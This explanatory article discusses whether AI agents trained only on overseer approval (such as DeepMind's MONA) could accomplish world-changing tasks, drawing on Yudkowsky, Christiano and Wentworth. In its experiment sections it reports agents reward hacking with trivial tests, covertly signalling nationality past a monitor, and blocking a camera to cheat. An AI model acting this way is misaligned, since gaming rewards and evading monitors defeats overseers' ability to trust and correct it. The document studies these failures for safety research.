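# Which transformative tasks are said to be beyond AI systems limited to what their overseers approve

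## The claim and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Some proposals rely on human approval, meaning that the system learns to take only actions that a person judges beforehand to be good. Several researchers think such a system might well be safe but would be of little use where it matters most, because the tasks on which humanity's survival may depend require plans that nobody would know to approve. Their examples include building machines molecule by molecule, making new scientific discoveries, doing alignment research that people can trust, and stopping rival developers from building a lethal AI. Critics answer that the necessary tasks are less ambitious, or that people judge plans better than these researchers think.

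Much of the dispute goes back to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and to two people there, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The dispute has taken place mostly in blog posts, chat transcripts and comment threads, where people use terms loosely.

### Agents, rewards and overseers

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly takes an action, observes the result, and chooses what to do next. For example, a coding agent reads a program, changes a line, runs the program, and changes another line. An advanced agent can work this way on hard problems in science and engineering, at or above the level of human experts. People in the field usually call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sets the threshold for AGI at having the basic mental machinery to reason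 about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do.

Bensinger uses the word "agent" broadly. In his sense, a system has goals if its outputs steer the world toward particular outcomes, even if it lacks consciousness, has several goals or unstable ones, or only produces text. He contrasts such systems with the digger wasp, which carries out its reflexes regardless of the consequences.

Developers give agents much of their skill through reinforcement learning. The agent tries something, a scoring procedure returns a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In outcome-based training, the reward measures results, such as tests passed or games won, and nobody has to understand how the agent got them. An agent can therefore find strategies that its developers never thought of. Some of those strategies earn the reward without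 doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, one commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), which revisits Yudkowsky's arguments, recalls that earlier models would more often get a clean test result by deleting the tests.

An overseer is whoever or whatever judges the agent's actions. This could be one person, a committee, or people working with AI assistants. Bensinger points out that people who carry messages between the parts of a system, or do physical work for it, may have no idea what they are helping to bring about. A signature given without that understanding does not count as approval in the sense used here.

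An approval-bounded agent is an AI agent whose training rewards each action only according to how good an overseer judges it to be before the agent takes it. The agent therefore gets no reward for a plan whose point the overseer cannot see, however well the plan would have worked. The label is convenient but not standard. The closest worked-out example is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a Google DeepMind training method that Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and colleagues introduced in *MONA* (2025).

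An AI is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers intended. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, explained how this could happen by comparing training with evolution. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but it produced brains that pursue things that used to go along with doing so. People now play video games, eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares feared that training by trial and adjustment would likewise produce systems that are very good at what they practised but internally aim at something else.

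Bensinger argues that this threatens everyone, not just the developer's profits, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. According to the thesis, agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as power, resources and their own continued existence. Humans use resources and can get in the way, so an agent that places no value on human survival and has an easy, reliable way to kill everyone has a reason to use it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, shares much of this worry. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity". He and Yudkowsky disagree about what it would take to prevent that.

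### The acute risk period

The acute risk period is the time when someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents them from doing so. Building one safe system does not end the period, because a careless developer could still build an unsafe one.

MIRI (2017) used the phrase in its December fundraising appeal that year, an early use though perhaps not the first. It argued that nobody can yet say with much confidence what a good long-run future looks like, so humanity needs a stable period to work it out, because people are likely to make irreversible decisions badly under time pressure. That period can begin only after the acute risk period has ended. MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would require a "risk-mitigating technology", and that the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AGI automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science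 and engineering tasks". The appeal named neither the technology nor the tasks. A reader who later asked what else might serve could offer only brain emulation and intelligence enhancement as guesses.

MIRI wanted the AGI for this job to be "minimal", meaning aligned and with the fewest capabilities that would suffice, because it thought every further capability makes alignment harder. If the job requires a minimum level of capability, a system can be too weak for it as well as too dangerous. The claim about approval-bounded agents is that they are too weak.

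MIRI did not hold all this as firmly as it might seem. A follow-up post, *Two Clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explained that the chain of steps described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things went well, and was not the organisation's own plan, as some readers had thought. The appeal also said that other, less likely paths deserved some resources. Soares's update of November 2018 dealt mainly with MIRI's research and its new practice of keeping results private. A reply on MIRI's behalf in the comments under the follow-up post said that some of its thinking on how the world could "successfully navigate the acute risk period" was sensitive, and that it had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing.

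### The claim in four premises

Yudkowsky was more forthcoming in September 2021, in a long online conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. According to the transcript of Ngo and Yudkowsky, he expected that even in the best case there would be only three months to two years in which very few actors had AGI. Within that window somebody would have to perform a feat that kept the world safe from everyone who acquired AGI afterwards. He thought the feat must require superintelligence, since otherwise people could simply go and do it now, and he knew of nothing they could do. Joined to the definition of an approval-bounded agent, this yields an argument in four numbered premises, the last of which should follow from the rest:

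1. The acute risk period ends only if someone accomplishes something very large.
2. Accomplishing it takes plans that people could not devise.
3. An overseer can approve only plans whose merit it can recognise.
4. So approval-bounded agents cannot supply what is needed.

The wording is a reconstruction, and it makes the argument look a little tidier than it is. When the philosopher David Chalmers asked for premises and a conclusion, Bensinger wrote a numbered argument covering the wider case for expecting catastrophe. He warned that people actually judged the probability from many lines of evidence, and that a deductive version mainly helped to organise discussion. The same is true of the argument here, so someone can think premise 2 is only 70% likely and still take the conclusion seriously.

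Premise 1 leaves open who accomplishes the large thing and by what means. Yudkowsky has in mind a pivotal act, an action that by itself greatly and lastingly improves humanity's chances, and he expects an AI to carry it out. But a treaty that stopped every dangerous project would also satisfy the premise. Premise 2 brings in AI, because it implies that humans could not come up with the necessary plans themselves.

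Premise 3 is nearly a truism, given that signing off on a plan without understanding it does not count as approval, but it leaves open how much time the overseer has. One commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, who defends much of Yudkowsky's case, grants that people could in principle understand a design for nanotechnology but adds that they might need months or years to understand it deeply. If the time available is as short as Yudkowsky thinks, a plan that takes too long to understand is no better than one that nobody can understand.

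The argument also has a logical gap. Premise 2 is about devising plans and premise 3 is about recognising good ones, but a person may recognise a good plan that they could never have devised. To reach premise 4, the argument must also assume that an overseer could not recognise the merit of plans that people could not devise. The change from "people" to "an overseer" matters too, since an overseer with AI assistants might recognise more than people could on their own. Much of the disagreement about approval is about this missing assumption. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as making it outright, by holding that humans could not verify the pivotal acts an AI proposed.

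Yudkowsky comes closest to holding the whole argument. Soares's agreement has to be inferred. In his 2018 update, he argued that an AGI built on principles like those of the machine learning of the day would be too opaque to align in practice. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he and Yudkowsky both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of cognitive ability, and should pursue human cognitive enhancement instead. Someone who believes that has little reason to expect an agent whose reach depends on present-day human judgement to end the acute risk period. This is evidence that Soares broadly accepts the conclusion, but not that he would accept every premise as written. Someone can also accept the conclusion and still try to end the period by other means. In 2023 MIRI turned to seeking an international agreement to halt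 progress toward smarter-than-human AI, which is an attempt to end the period without any such agent.

Christiano rejects premise 1. He says "no particular act needs to be pivotal" because aligned AI systems can reduce the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise have used to grow. He also doubts premise 2. He expects AI systems to become very useful, including for alignment research, before they become catastrophically dangerous, and he expects early systems to carry out big technological projects by combining skills they learned on small tasks. He disputes the assumption that links premise 3 to premise 2 on the grounds that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development. By his own account, he states most of these disagreements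 without arguing for them.

*MONA* accepts a qualified form of premise 3 and treats it as an advantage. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict, and they add that this does not depend on humans noticing when an agent misbehaves. According to *MONA*, such an agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies, since they bring no extra approval and probably have added disadvantages. The limit applies only to strategies that span many steps. Within a single step the agent still optimises for reward in the ordinary way, and developers can choose how much of its foresight comes from approval. None of this commits *MONA* to premise 1 or premise 2. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked Lindner whether the method could yield AI smarter than humans.

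### Lacking the idea and lacking the hands

"Could not devise", in premise 2, covers two different situations. A task is insight-limited if people cannot do it because they lack the ideas. Suppose a car stalls on damp mornings and no mechanic in town can work out why. Hiring ten more mechanics with the same training and manual will probably not help. A task is labour-limited if people could do it step by step, but not fast enough or at sufficient scale. An example is indexing a century of handwritten parish registers. Any clerk can read a page and type out the names, but there are four hundred thousand pages.

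The distinction matters because it affects how well an overseer can judge the work. The parish can check any page of the index against the register, whereas the car's owner has to decide whether to pay for a repair whose principle neither she nor her mechanic understands. If the tasks that would end the acute risk period are mostly labour-limited, premise 2 is false in the sense the argument needs, and an approval-bounded agent might do them through a very large number of steps that each make sense to the overseer. In its 2017 appeal, MIRI called AGI the most likely way to get the necessary technology "sufficiently soon", but that would be true whether people lacked the ideas or only the time, so the appeal does not settle which kind of task MIRI meant.

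Opinions about the tasks depend partly on what people expect future AI systems to be like. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as fairly confident that these systems will understand many things about the world that humans do not. Christiano himself finds this very unclear, and thinks it possible that they will understand less than people do and make up for it with advantages such as speed. Such systems would help greatly with registers, but it is doubtful whether they would help with the car.

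Some tasks are hard to classify as limited by insight or by labour. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined that a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, would for some reason immediately save the world. He thought it might then be plausible to do this safely by building a "shallow mind" that had memorised a huge number of simple proof patterns and could search through them very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. Such a machine would have proved the conjecture by something much more like labour, even though mathematicians would have called the problem insight-limited.

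## What an agent trained on approval can and cannot learn

Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* suggests building machines that aim at a person's approval instead of at a goal. In the essay, a machine called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. If Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win.

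Christiano accepted that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. He thought this limit was less severe than it sounds, because Arthur only predicts Hugh's ratings and Hugh does not actually have to give them. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than a real person has time for. The imagined Hugh can also have powerful computers, a staff of assistants, or advice from Arthur itself.

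Hugh can also judge smaller things than moves. A chess program constantly chooses which lines of play to explore next, and Hugh could rate those choices instead of the final move. If the program makes billions of such choices, each sensible to Hugh, Christiano expected the whole to be much smarter than Hugh, and he accepted that a system built from approved parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand. Whether such a system is still approval-bounded depends on which of its choices count as actions. If the small choices do, the overseer can recognise the merit of every one of them and the system can still carry out a plan that nobody would have known to approve, so premise 4 does not follow. But Hugh is then less protected, because sensible-looking choices could also add up to a harmful plan.

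One of Christiano's three biggest concerns was whether an agent trained on approval would generally be as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether that would take an extremely powerful overseer. He said he was "cautiously optimistic". If the agent were smarter than its overseer expected, he said, it could not use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans. He called this a serious problem, but one that people could fix by trial and error.

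### From ordinary training to MONA

MONA turns the idea into a training method, and the easiest way to understand it is to start from ordinary reinforcement learning and change one thing at a time. Suppose an agent is at step *i* of a task, in a situation $s_i$, and must choose an action $a$. Ordinary training pushes it toward the action that makes this sum largest:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

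The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is the reward the agent can expect from all later steps up to the last one, *T*. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Most of the agent's foresight comes from the second term. If an action earns nothing now but leads to a large reward ten steps later, training reinforces it, even if no one understands the connection.

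Myopic optimisation drops the second term and leaves only $r(s_i, a)$. An agent trained this way is short-sighted, and for many tasks it would be useless. MONA therefore adds a different source of foresight:

$$r^{I}(s_i, a) + r^{A}(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the approval term, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent still learns to take actions for their later benefits, but only where the overseer expects those benefits.

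In an invented example, a coding agent writes tests and then a program, which it scores against those tests. A grader who checks only whether the tests are correct gives 1 point for either thorough tests or very easy ones. The program then earns 0.6 points on thorough tests or 1 point on easy ones. Ordinary training without discounting counts the total, which is 1.6 with thorough tests and 2 with easy ones, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Myopic training counts only the grader's point for the tests, which is the same for both kinds, so the agent learns no preference. If an overseer thinks thorough tests are more useful and adds half a point for them, the agent learns to write thorough tests. This works even if the overseer has never thought that an agent could cheat with easy tests.

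*MONA* states this more formally using causal diagrams. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the situation and rewards of the current step. Those rewards include the overseer's approval, so the agent still has a reason to make the overseer think well of a bad action.

The overseer must decide whether to approve an action without observing what it led to. The overseer may read the agent's explanation, ask another AI, run a prediction market, or commission a research project that takes far longer than the agent would have in practice. But basing approval on how things turned out would bring back the expected later reward in the form of approval. MONA is stricter here than Christiano's essay, which lists hindsight among the resources Hugh could use. In a comment under the post about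 *MONA*, Shah recommends a small exception for agents that operate computers, which is to show the overseer the immediate result of an action, because that seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes.

### The three experiments

*MONA*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both kinds of agent received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps affected what they learned to do at earlier ones.

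The first setting is the coding task from the example above, with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a second copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. The researchers also kept a better set of tests that the agent never saw. Because the model was already good at such problems, they told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had something to learn.

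Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents learned to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that did little more than pass them. They scored well on their own tests but badly on the hidden ones. The MONA agents earned less measured reward but did better on the hidden tests, although they too had tried easy tests during training. Some of them cheated in another way, by writing a program that listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so MONA does not prevent it. In this experiment, a penalty on long programs removed the advantage of doing so.

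The second setting concerns loan applications. The researchers generated applicants at random and arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, even an indirect one. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only its own summary. An honest agent could therefore decide correctly about 70% of the time.

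The ordinary agents scored close to perfect while almost never triggering the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, and the agents' performance collapsed. The agents had learned to signal nationality through the tone of their summaries. In one example, the summary was favourable for a Welsh applicant but full of doubts for an English applicant with the same finances. The MONA agents reached roughly the 70% that was possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their performance.

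The researchers tested the rule about outcomes in the same setting. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the agent's summary, and they used the result as the approval. The hidden signalling came back, because the agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. This is the best evidence that the rule matters, because training was still short-sighted and only the source of the approval had changed.

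The third setting is a four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points for every other step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the camera ends the episode when it detects this. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and score twice. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent looked in training. With good approval, an agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in one box as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, there was some number of steps at which it did well without blocking the camera.

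Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, an unreviewed preprint from March by an independent researcher, returned to the grid. It reports that ordinary agents cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA agents never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures come from data the original team had released, not from new training. In his own experiments, Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple models that had to learn to tell good behaviour from cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated but did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, against roughly a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The result could therefore mean that imperfect approval makes agents much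 less capable, or only that he stopped training too early.

These experiments are small, and the researchers designed the settings so that cheating would increase reward and be easy to spot. The results are decent evidence that MONA removes one motive for cheating, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah claim no more than that in their post on *MONA*. They say that a harmful sequence of steps might happen to look best to the overseer at every step, and that an agent might reason its way into committing its future self to some goal, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

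The experiments provide much less evidence about usefulness. In every setting, people understand what good behaviour looks like, and the strategies that MONA kept the agents from learning were all bad, so an approval-bounded agent could hardly have lost anything valuable.

### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game baffled top players and looked like a blunder, but after the game people understood that it was brilliant. *MONA* uses the move as an example of what its own method would probably miss.

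Outcome-based training can find such a move because it rewards only winning. If a panel of Go masters had rated each move before seeing how the game went, they would have marked this one down, and the agent would have learned to avoid it. According to *MONA*, the move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with the method, because the foresight behind it surprised people. More generally, agents trained this way will not learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent.

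The researchers think this limitation is worth accepting for systems far more capable than people, because most real tasks lack Go's clear test of success. The rules of Go determine exactly who has won, so a strange strategy that keeps winning is a good one. Elsewhere, when an agent scores well with a baffling plan, the plan may be excellent, or it may have led to a situation where the score no longer measures success. The researchers doubt that people can always tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to check.

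This comes close to conceding premise 3, but the method allows more than Move 37 suggests. *MONA* proves that an agent can outperform the expert who approves its actions. If the expert can accurately predict how well she would do from any position, training pushes the agent toward the action that would leave her best placed to continue, even if she would never have thought of it. The agent is then guaranteed to do at least as well as she would from any starting point, and it may do better. If she had perfect foresight, the agent would learn the best possible strategy. So the agent is limited by how well the expert can judge a position she is shown, and she may be much better at that than at finding the position herself. That ability would not have been enough for Move 37, though, because the masters could see the stone on the board and still thought it was a mistake.

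Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that an agent trained on approval could still work at a speed and scale no human could match, which might make new strategies possible. For example, it could follow up ten thousand leads in a week by a method its overseer would approve for any one of them, which nobody would have tried by hand. This might be enough for the labour-limited tasks of the previous section. They say the agent could also come up with a new plan and explain to people why it would work. An agent that could have explained Move 37 convincingly before playing it would have had a chance of approval. It is hard to know whether such an explanation existed, since people came to appreciate the move after seeing how the game went. It is also unclear how well people can judge plans they could not have devised. A convincing explanation earns approval whether or not it is true, and *MONA* warns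 that letting agents argue for their actions can make cheating within a single step more likely.

What the agent can learn also depends on what the overseer tries to predict. In the most cautious version, she asks whether an action would help if she had to finish the task herself, which rules out any plan she could not carry out. In a looser version, which the researchers usually prefer and used in their main experiments, she asks how useful the action is if the agent carries on. She could also pass the question to a research team or prediction market that can predict further ahead, and the agent could then learn plans that are beyond her but not beyond them. A market is risky because its traders bet on what will score well. In the loan setting, they might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect a high score, and bid up the behaviour she wanted to prevent.

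Larger steps also give the agent more freedom, since MONA does not limit what it does within a step. The researchers advise keeping steps well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. They admit that a very capable system might need very short steps, and nobody knows how short.

### How sure the overseer has to be

Even an overseer who suspects that an opaque plan is excellent may be right to turn it down. Suppose that a familiar plan is worth 60 units of whatever the overseer cares about. An opaque plan is worth 100 if it is good and minus 1,000 if it is bad. (All of these numbers are invented.) If *p* is the overseer's probability that the opaque plan is good, she should approve it only if

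$$100p - 1000(1 - p) > 60$$

This simplifies to $1100p > 1060$, so she has to be more than about 96.4% sure. At 95%, the opaque plan has an expected value of 45, so the familiar plan is better. If she faces twenty such choices and her 95% is accurate, she will turn down nineteen good plans to avoid one bad one and still come out 300 units ahead.

Suppose instead that the agent is trained on measured results, and that the measurement misses the damage, so the opaque plan scores 100 whether it is good or bad. The agent then learns to prefer the opaque plan at any value of *p*, because 100 is more than 60. The MONA researchers worry about this case. If the measurement were reliable, the agent could learn which opaque plans were good, and the overseer's caution would only make the results worse.

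How the overseer rates actions also matters. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that his overseer, Hugh, knows whether it will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur will drive across, since that is 99% likely to be the best action. The same ratings would make Arthur choose the opaque plan whenever it was more than 50% likely to be good. Hugh has to make his ratings reflect the size of the possible loss, or give high ratings only to actions that are wise given what Arthur knows.

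The threshold is very sensitive to the numbers. If a bad plan loses only 100 units, the overseer needs to be just over 80% sure the plan is good. The threshold also depends on the value of the familiar plan. Someone who accepts premises 1 and 2 thinks that the plans people already understand will not end the acute risk period, and may value them at, say, minus 500. With the original gain and loss, the threshold then drops to about 45%. So two overseers with the same opinion of an opaque plan could reasonably disagree about approving it, because they value the familiar plan differently.

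But a low threshold does not help an overseer who has no good way to estimate *p*. The agent has learned to propose whatever earns approval. If it considers thousands of opaque plans, some will look better to her than they are, and she is most likely to see those. An overseer who feels 97% sure of a plan selected this way should probably be much less sure.

### What rewarding steps costs in practice

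Some experiments have tested whether agents perform worse when training rewards their steps instead of their results. Most of these experiments involve language models doing mathematics, where a grader can mark either the final answer or each line of the working.

Early results were fairly encouraging for step-by-step feedback. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used mathematical word problems to compare marking only the answers with marking the steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that they found marking only the answers took fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while marking the steps greatly reduced errors in the working. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released a large set of step-by-step marks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits them with showing that this kind of feedback can improve mathematical reasoning.

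DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had less success with reward models that score individual steps, and reported in its 2025 account of building the reasoning model R1 that it had given them up. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that a program can often check a final answer reliably, but the scores for steps usually come from another trained model, which may be biased or badly calibrated, and the agent may learn to exploit its mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that scores for steps are harder to collect, but scoring only the answer does not show which step caused a success or a failure.

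In July 2026, Palandye and colleagues directly compared training on final answers with training on steps. They trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The model got 33.1% of the test problems right before training, 53.8% after training on final answers, and 63.7% after training on steps. Most mixtures of the two methods scored in between, but one that put only a little weight on the steps scored 49.3%, lower than training on final answers alone.

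According to the abstract, training on steps also produced better reasoning, but the paper's own table suggests the opposite. On a sample of 45 problems, the working was logically sound 22% of the time for the model trained on steps, 40% for the one trained on answers, and 56% for the untrained model. The model trained on steps tended to write far too many steps. This looks like a mild case of cheating within steps, since the model earned reward for lines that matched the expected calculations, whether or not the whole argument made sense.

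Rewarding steps improved accuracy in this study, but that doesn't show that approval-bounded agents lose no performance, because the training differs from MONA in important ways. Most work of this kind adds up the rewards for all the steps, so an agent can still learn to do something odd early on because it leads to higher rewards later. The ordinary agents in *MONA* also had step-by-step rewards, and they still learned to cheat.

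The marks often come from a source that MONA rules out. Palandye and colleagues compared each step with a worked solution, which an overseer facing a new problem would not have. Other researchers base their marks on results. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes several methods that train a model to predict, from a partly finished answer, how likely it is to end in success. Such a model could give a high mark to a step that nobody understands because similar steps have worked before. An agent trained on those marks might well find its own Move 37, but it would not be approval-bounded.

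The tasks are also too easy to show how much performance is lost by training on approval. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that an agent that maximises its total reward for steps will also get the best final result if, roughly, the actions that earn the most step reward are all among those that lead to that result. If the step rewards rank a worse action above the best one, the agent will learn the worse action. A grader with the answers to grade-school problems will seldom make that mistake, but the Go masters would have made it at move 37. A more informative experiment, which *MONA* does not include, would train a Go program only on human experts' ratings of each move, given before anyone knew the result, and measure how far it fell short of a program trained on wins.

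## Whether people can judge a plan they could not have devised

Whether people can judge a plan they could not have devised depends on how much easier it is to check a plan than to produce one. If checking is much easier, an overseer can use plans far beyond any she could have devised. Yudkowsky thinks she cannot do this for the plans that matter.

### The thirteenth-century air conditioner

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that no AI output could both save the world and be something people could check beforehand. An AI that is smarter than people in some field, he says, considers possibilities that they never think of. Its plan also takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people cannot work out everything the plan will do. If people cannot already save the world themselves, he reasons, a plan that would save it must rest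 on something they do not know, even if that is only the fact that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. They therefore cannot predict the plan's effects from what they do know. If they could foresee every effect, Yudkowsky says, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why cold air comes out. The machine compresses a vapour until it turns to liquid and gives off heat outdoors, then lets the liquid evaporate indoors, which draws heat from the room. The drawings would show every pipe, but not how pressure changes the temperature at which a fluid boils. He used the example to argue that a superintelligence could manipulate people by methods they would not understand even if they saw them, because people understand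 their own minds so poorly. The example applies equally well to a plan to build a machine or a medicine.

However, the example only partly supports his conclusion, because a test can show that a plan works long before anyone knows whether it is safe. A thirteenth-century builder who somehow had the parts could run the machine and feel the cold air, but he would have much more trouble finding out what else it did. Air conditioners used chlorofluorocarbons for decades, and the engineers who introduced them did not know that these chemicals damage the ozone layer.

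Training on approval also limits what an agent can learn from tests. An overseer can approve building one machine as a test, and then more if it works, but MONA does not reward the agent for results, so the agent would not learn from the success.

Yudkowsky's standard is also high. A city council approves a bridge without foreseeing all its effects, because it trusts the engineers' calculations and has seen similar bridges stay up. The council can do this partly because nobody designed the bridge to fool it, but Yudkowsky does not think people can assume the same about an AI's plan.

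### How general the gap is

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the claim that people could not check plans they could not have devised "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly all research and development. He gives no examples, but Wei gives two in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Sudoku puzzles take a long time to solve and almost none to check, and a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. The alignment researcher Jan Leike writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but find it much easier to judge whether something is a bug once a second AI has pointed it out.

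John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He gives the example of computer programs that halt, or eventually finish running. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Wentworth suspects that people who think checking is generally easier got the idea from NP, a class of problems that computer scientists define by how easy the answers are to check. Many of these problems seem much harder to solve than to check, but that is little evidence about problems outside the class.

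One reply was that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. She can ask for one that obviously halts and send back anything else. Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for a program that seems fine to her but isn't. His critic had looked at entries to a contest for deceptively written software and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Another participant objected that confirming a reported flaw is much easier than confirming that no flaws remain.

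Wentworth makes a broader complaint about delegation in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* describes a portable air conditioner (a modern one, unrelated to Yudkowsky's) that was apparently the top-rated new model on Amazon. It was rated 4.7 out of 5, and only four of its 104 reviews gave it one star. Its single hose blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Most buyers did not notice the problem even after using the machine at home. Someone who later looked into it estimated that it was 20–30% less efficient than a two-hose design, which is a substantial loss but smaller than Wentworth had implied.

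One critic replied to Wentworth that a refrigerator's flaws don't matter here unless building a better one is easier than noticing them. This seems right as a defence of what Christiano actually said. Wentworth shows that checking is often hard, but a buyer who cannot judge refrigerators well is usually even worse at making them. There are exceptions. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's list recalled translators complaining that when they corrected a machine's translation, they had to redo most of the work to find out whether it was right.

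But the overseer needs to know whether her checking is good enough, not whether it is easier than producing. How good it must be depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. At worst, the single-hose air conditioner is likely to leave a bedroom too warm. If a missed flaw could kill everyone, checking might be a thousand times easier than producing and still not be reliable enough.

### What there is to check

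Formal proof is the best case for Christiano's side, which holds that people can recognise a solution they could not have found. A computer can check each line of a proof against fixed rules, no matter how strange the strategy is or who devised it. The overseer still has to make sure that the theorem is the one she wanted proved, and for software this can be a lot of work. Wentworth finds that specifying a program in a formal language often takes as long as writing it, if he knows exactly what he wants at all.

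Christiano's position is also stronger when people can test results cheaply and often. If an agent proposes a new alloy, a laboratory can measure its strength by bending a small bar until it breaks, even if nobody understands why the alloy is so strong. But people learn only about what they thought to measure, and the laboratory may never check whether the alloy gives off something poisonous when it corrodes.

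People can find out whether other plans work only by carrying them out. For example, a greenhouse trial of a self-spreading organism meant to wipe out a crop pest would reveal little about what the organism would do across a continent. Yudkowsky's argument fully applies if failure would be irreversible, since the overseer then has to rely on prediction. People can try again if failure would do little damage and its causes would be easy to trace, which strengthens Christiano's position. Wentworth points out that the causes are often hard to trace. He imagines an expensive product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. It launches once and fails. The worker who made the "backup yellow connector widget" cannot tell whether he did his job properly, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

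Finally, nobody has a test for some judgements, such as which refrigerator would be best for Wentworth according to his own long-term values. He says that even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof, he could not tell whether its assumptions about those values were right. The overseer can rely only on arguments for such questions, and may not know which considerations matter, so these cases support Wentworth's view. Judging alignment work may be partly like this too.

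A single plan can require several of these kinds of checks. It might depend on a chemical reaction that a laboratory can test in an afternoon and on a guess about how foreign governments will respond. The overseer could be almost certain about the chemistry and still have no good reason to approve the plan.

### One thousand proposals

How reliable a check is also depends on how often the source of the proposals produces good ones. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are good, and a checker accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. She accepts 9 good proposals and about 10 bad ones. Slightly more than half of what she accepts is bad, even though she rejects 99% of the bad proposals.

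Her work is still very useful, since only one proposal in 100 was good before she looked at them. If a second checker had the same error rates but made mistakes unrelated to hers, he would pass about 8 of the 9 good proposals she approved and probably none of the bad ones. If the same things fooled both of them, he would add almost nothing.

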